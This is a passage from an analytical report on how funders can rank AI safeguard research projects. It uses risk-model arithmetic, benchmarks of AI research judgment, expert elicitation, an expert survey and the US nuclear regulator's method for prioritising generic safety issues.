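|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.006 | 0.009 |
| 0.5 | 0.0105 | 0.007 |
| 0 | 0.015 | 0.005 |

Security ranks first only if k is above 0.77. The funder would need a good deal of confidence in the forecasts to let them outweigh a threefold difference in F-V. But training, monitoring and review have equal F-V scores, so even a weak forecast helps in choosing among them.

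To estimate k, a funder would need a record of past forecasts and their results. Most available evidence on research judgment measures something slightly different.

### Evidence on research judgment

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether AI models can tell which of two AI safety research proposals experienced researchers prefer. The benchmark has 92 pairs of proposals, all written by an AI model. The best model, Claude Fable 5, matched the researchers' preferences 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for other researchers. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance. Fable 5 scored 69% on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions, and comparing such proposals is closer to a funder's task.

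The human figure applies only to clear cases. Baig and colleagues recruited ten researchers, who scored proposals alone, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Before discussion, two researchers agreed on which of two proposals was better only 53% of the time. Agreement rose to 68% for revised judgments made with strong confidence. The 92 pairs come from these confident judgments and include only proposals that the researcher scored at least two points apart out of five.

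A funder's shortlist would probably include many closer cases. If each researcher independently picks the better proposal with probability p, two of them agree with probability p² + (1 − p)². If they agree 53% of the time, p is about 0.62, or lower if they tend to make the same mistakes.

In the recorded discussions, 23% of the disagreement came from different empirical expectations, such as how well a technique would generalise. Another 21% came from differences over importance, tractability and novelty or how to combine them, and 17% came from misreading a proposal. A risk model could settle part of the 21%, because it specifies how to combine the importance of an event with the size of a change. It would not help with the different empirical expectations, which are about the size of the change itself.

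TASTE compares preferences with other preferences, so it does not measure whether the preferred projects work better. Researchers could agree 77% of the time and still share a mistaken expectation. Chen and colleagues collected ideas from experienced researchers, who presumably submitted ideas they thought would work, but for three of the seven failures none of those ideas passed both tests.

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured judgment by results. AI models were given eight open-ended development tasks, including training models to resist adversarial prompts. The model being tested proposed experiments and interpreted the results, while a separate coding agent ran the experiments, with a limit of 40 hours of computing on one chip. At least two human experts attempted each task under the same conditions, and the best human attempt on each task was the baseline. Claude Opus 5.5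 was 2.3 times as efficient with computing time as that baseline (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37) and cost about a thirtieth as much as the average human attempt.

AI judgment did better here than in TASTE, but the task was easier because the model saw the result of each experiment before choosing the next, and Jaffe and Sherburn designed the tasks to give quick feedback. A model that is good at this kind of search may still be unable to predict what the search will find. For safeguards that researchers can test quickly, the result suggests an alternative, which is to fund a short trial of each project and forecast from the trial results.

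*rTaste* (2026) comes closer to testing prediction. AI agents read a recent paper on language processing, proposed five inexpensive experiments, and predicted their outcomes. The study compared these predictions with the actual results of every proposal. It found no evidence that the experiment an agent chose from its own list was better than the one it had written first.

A funder could run a similar test on safeguard research using unpublished results. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes an OpenAI test of this kind in biology. Seven academics supplied 21 unpublished results, and a model estimated the probability that each experiment would support a given hypothesis. For safeguards, the forecaster would predict the new failure rate. The sample would also have to be larger. With 21 yes-or-no results, the standard error of a success rate is about 11 percentage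 points, so a forecaster who is right 60% of the time would be hard to distinguish from one who is guessing.

### Asking experts for numbers

AI risk models already depend on expert estimates, but the experts are not usually estimating what research will achieve. Murray and colleagues use the IDEA protocol, in which experts make separate estimates, discuss them and revise them. Each expert gives a most likely value and a confidence interval for a parameter. The team fits a probability distribution to these numbers and samples repeatedly from the distributions to get a range for the total risk. Few people know both AI and a field such as cybersecurity, so the team also explores using language models as extra estimators, after checking them against human experts.

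The same procedure could produce a forecast for a research project. Suppose experts say that the monitor project would most likely bring m down to 0.06, but that the result could be anywhere from 0.03 to 0.3. If the analyst uses a triangular distribution, which rises in a straight line to the most likely value and falls in a straight line after it, the average is the mean of the three numbers:

(0.03 + 0.06 + 0.3) / 3 = 0.13

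The average fall in m is therefore 0.17, and the expected risk reduction is 0.017. An analyst who asked only for the most likely fall would estimate a risk reduction of 0.024, which is about 40% too high, because the actual fall could be short of the most likely value by much more than it could exceed it.

Good ranges are hard to get. Jackson and colleagues list getting well-calibrated estimates from experts as one of the challenges for Bayesian networks. An expert's 90% ranges are well calibrated if they contain the true value nine times out of ten. Calibration is also hard to check for AI risk as a whole because, according to Murray and colleagues, there is little data on harm that can be linked directly to AI. Comparing language models with human experts does not solve that problem, because both could be wrong in the same way.

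Funders can check forecasts about safeguards sooner than forecasts about severe incidents, which may not happen for decades. A team can usually measure a monitor's miss rate in a test soon after finishing a project. If funders recorded a numerical range for each project and compared it with the measured result, they could find out within a few years whether their ranges were too narrow or too optimistic. Murray and colleagues make a similar argument for numerical risk models, that a prediction of a tenfold increase is easier to prove wrong than a prediction of a "significant" one. Measured results would still overstate the benefit if safeguards perform better in tests than in use.

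### Expert surveys without a risk model

A funder could skip the fault tree and ask experts which research is most promising. O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025) did this in *Expert Survey* for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a research organisation. They invited 515 researchers to rate 105 areas of AI reliability and security research. The 53 who took part rated only the areas in their own fields.

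The survey's two main questions measured importance and tractability by asking respondents how strongly they agreed with a statement, on a scale from one to five. For importance, the statement was that solving an area's core problems, and using the solutions, would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm from AI, defined as more than 100 deaths or $10 billion in damage. For tractability, it was that another $10 million over two years would lead to significant, measurable progress. An area's "promise" was the product of its two average scores.

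This has the same form as a finite-change calculation:

fall in risk = largest possible fall in risk × proportional cut

In the survey, importance takes the place of the first factor because, like F-V, it assumes a complete solution, and tractability takes the place of the second. The survey therefore avoids the main weakness of ranking by F-V alone. It also holds the budget fixed.

The two areas closest to the developer's example differ mainly in tractability. Oversight and monitoring of AI agents scored 4.67 for importance and 4.22 for tractability, while security for model weights scored 4.50 and 3.25. Their promise scores were 19.7 and 14.6, because respondents considered them almost equally important but thought $10 million would achieve less for weight security. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that security areas of this kind need larger programmes over several years.

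The scores do not measure amounts of risk, though. In the developer's tree, completely solving monitoring would remove three times as much risk as completely solving theft. Respondents might reasonably give monitoring a five for importance and theft a four, since solving either would reduce risk significantly. Suppose they understand two projects perfectly, and give a five for tractability to a security project that would cut theft by 90% and a three to a monitor project that would cut misses by 50%. The security project ranks first, with a score of 20 (4 × 5) against 15 (5 × 3), but it would reduce R by only 0.009, while the monitor project would reduce it by 0.015.

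Small numbers of raters add to the problem. The area that ranked first, on how new capabilities emerge as models grow, had a promise score of 21.25, but only four people rated its tractability and three its importance. All three gave its importance a five. If one of them had given it a four, the area would have ranked third, and a three would have put it sixth. The survey was anonymous, so O'Brien and colleagues could not check whether people favoured their own research areas. They advise readers to treat the results as directional.

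A survey like this also scores each area separately, so it cannot show that two projects would reduce the same risk. It may be most useful in a finite-change ranking for producing a shortlist. Experts could then estimate the actual changes in failure probabilities for the items on it.

### The nuclear regulator's ranking of safety issues

The NRC faced a similar problem on a much larger scale. By the late 1970s it had a long list of generic safety issues, which are concerns that may affect many nuclear plants. The NRC's *Appendix G*, a history of the programme, describes several attempts to rank them. In 1979 the staff began giving each issue points for qualities such as safety significance and deadline pressure. The accident at Three Mile Island that year raised many new issues, and the staff concluded that the points were too subjective.

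The staff replaced the points with estimates of how much risk would fall if the NRC changed its requirements to resolve the issue, and how much the change would cost the NRC and the industry. The commission approved the method in December 1983. Between then and 1999, the programme processed about 836 issues. The risk estimate is a finite-change measure in which the change is a new requirement rather than a research project.

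A hypothetical issue shows how the ranking worked. Suppose a new maintenance rule would lower a pump's failure probability from 0.01 to 0.004, and that B for the pump is 0.001 a year. The rule would reduce the frequency of core melt by

0.001 × (0.01 − 0.004) = 0.000006 per reactor per year

One threshold for the top category, HIGH, was 0.00001 per reactor per year. An issue with at least a tenth of that was MEDIUM, so the pump issue is MEDIUM by this test. Another threshold for HIGH was 0.0005 per year for all affected reactors together. The pump issue would total 0.0006 and be HIGH if the rule applied to 100 reactors, but it would total 0.00012 and stay MEDIUM if the rule applied to only 20. Issues with 1% to 10% of a HIGH threshold were LOW, and those with less were DROP.

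These categories allow for poor forecasts. Each of the middle ones covers a factor of ten, so an estimate near the middle of one could be about three times too high or too low without changing category. The NRC also ranked an issue HIGH if its estimate was unusually uncertain and the upper end would be a serious concern. A HIGH ranking meant that staff would study the issue with tests and risk assessments and compare the costs and benefits of several solutions, but it did not commit the NRC to a new requirement. The first estimate only had to be good enough to choose which issues to study.

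Such wide categories would be less useful for the developer's four projects. Their reductions in R range from 0.005 to 0.027, a difference of less than a factor of six, so all four could fit into one category. The NRC's method works better for sorting hundreds of ideas than for choosing among a few good ones.

Opinions differ on the programme's record. The NRC's *Resolution of Generic Safety Issues* calls the staff's evaluations "effective in identifying and resolving in a timely manner" the issues with significant potential risk. The watchdog group POGO's *Who the Hell is Regulating Who?* (1996) found that the NRC had closed more than half of 62 high-priority issues since 1984 with "No Requirement", and accused it of dismissing them without fixing them. One example is water hammer, a pressure surge that can rupture pipes. The NRC closed that issue in 1984 without requiring changes at operating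 plants. POGO lists five documented events at a single plant, Watts Bar in Tennessee, some before the closure and some after.

Neither account compares the predicted reductions in risk with what happened. When the NRC closed an issue without imposing a requirement, it may have failed to act on a real danger, or closer study may have found less danger than the first estimate. The second explanation has some support, because the NRC later raised its thresholds to remove an "apparently excessive margin for initial uncertainties" and to reduce work that did not improve safety. An issue is also more likely to reach the top of a list if its estimate is too high, which is the error that the factor k corrects, so high first estimates would tend to shrink on closer study even if the staff had no bias.

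### What ranges can settle

A funder may be able to rank some projects without a single best forecast. The simplest method is a break-even test. The monitor project beats the security project if it would reduce m by more than ten times as much as the security project would reduce w. Since w is 0.01, reducing m by more than 0.1 is enough whatever the security project achieves. If the security project could at most halve the probability of theft, reducing m by more than 0.05 would be enough.

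The factor of ten depends on the estimates of t and v, since B for the monitor is tv. If t is between 0.1 and 0.3 and v is between 0.4 and 0.6, the factor is between about 6 and 25. The funder can check whether this uncertainty affects the ranking by comparing the factor with the ratio of the two forecast falls. With the earlier forecasts of 0.27 for the monitor and 0.005 for theft, that ratio is 54. This is more than 25, so monitoring ranks higher throughout the range.

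Interval comparison extends this to several projects. The analyst calculates the lowest and highest plausible fall in R for each one. A project is certainly better than another if its lowest value is above the other's highest. If the ranges overlap, they are not enough to determine the order. Suppose experts give the developer these ranges.

| Project | Fall in probability | B | Fall in R |
|---|---|---|---|
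| Monitoring (M) | 0.06 to 0.27 | 0.10 | 0.006 to 0.027 |
| Human review (V) | 0.15 to 0.25 | 0.06 | 0.009 to 0.015 |
| Training (T) | 0.02 to 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.003 to 0.0075 |
| Security (W) | 0.002 to 0.005 | 1 | 0.002 to 0.005 |

Review is certainly better than training and security, and monitoring is certainly better than security. The other three comparisons are undecided, but a funder who can support only one project can still rule out training and security and choose between review and monitoring.

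The ranges must be specific to each project to be this useful. Published improvements in AI safeguards were cuts of 12% to 97%. If the funder used that range for every project, R would fall by 0.0036 to 0.029 for training, monitoring or review, and by 0.0012 to 0.0097 for security. These ranges all overlap, so the funder could not eliminate any project. Ranges that are too narrow are also a problem. If the lowest plausible fall in m were 0.04 instead of 0.06, monitoring would no longer be certain to beat security.

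One project can also be certain to be better than another even when their ranges overlap. Suppose the monitoring and review projects would each lower their event's probability by exactly 0.2, but t could be anywhere from 0.1 to 0.4. Monitoring would lower R by 0.1t, which is 0.01 to 0.04, and review would lower it by 0.06t, which is 0.006 to 0.024. The ranges overlap, but monitoring is better for every value of t because t multiplies both reductions. An analyst should therefore compare projects at the same values of any parameters they share, instead of comparing separately calculated ranges.

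The table leaves the choice between monitoring and review undecided, but the funder can compare the most that each choice could give up. Choosing monitoring could give up at most 0.009, if monitoring achieved 0.006 when review would have achieved 0.015. Choosing review could give up at most 0.018, if review achieved 0.009 when monitoring would have achieved 0.027. A funder who wants to limit the largest possible loss should choose monitoring.

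A rough probability may be enough to choose by expected risk reduction. If the monitoring project would end at one of the two extremes, and the better extreme has more than a 43% chance, its expected risk reduction is higher than even the best result for review. A short trial of the monitor could also help, even if it measured the improvement only roughly. If m would fall by more than 0.15, monitoring is better whatever review achieves within its range, and if m would fall by less than 0.09, review is better. Between those values, the funder also needs a closer estimate for review.
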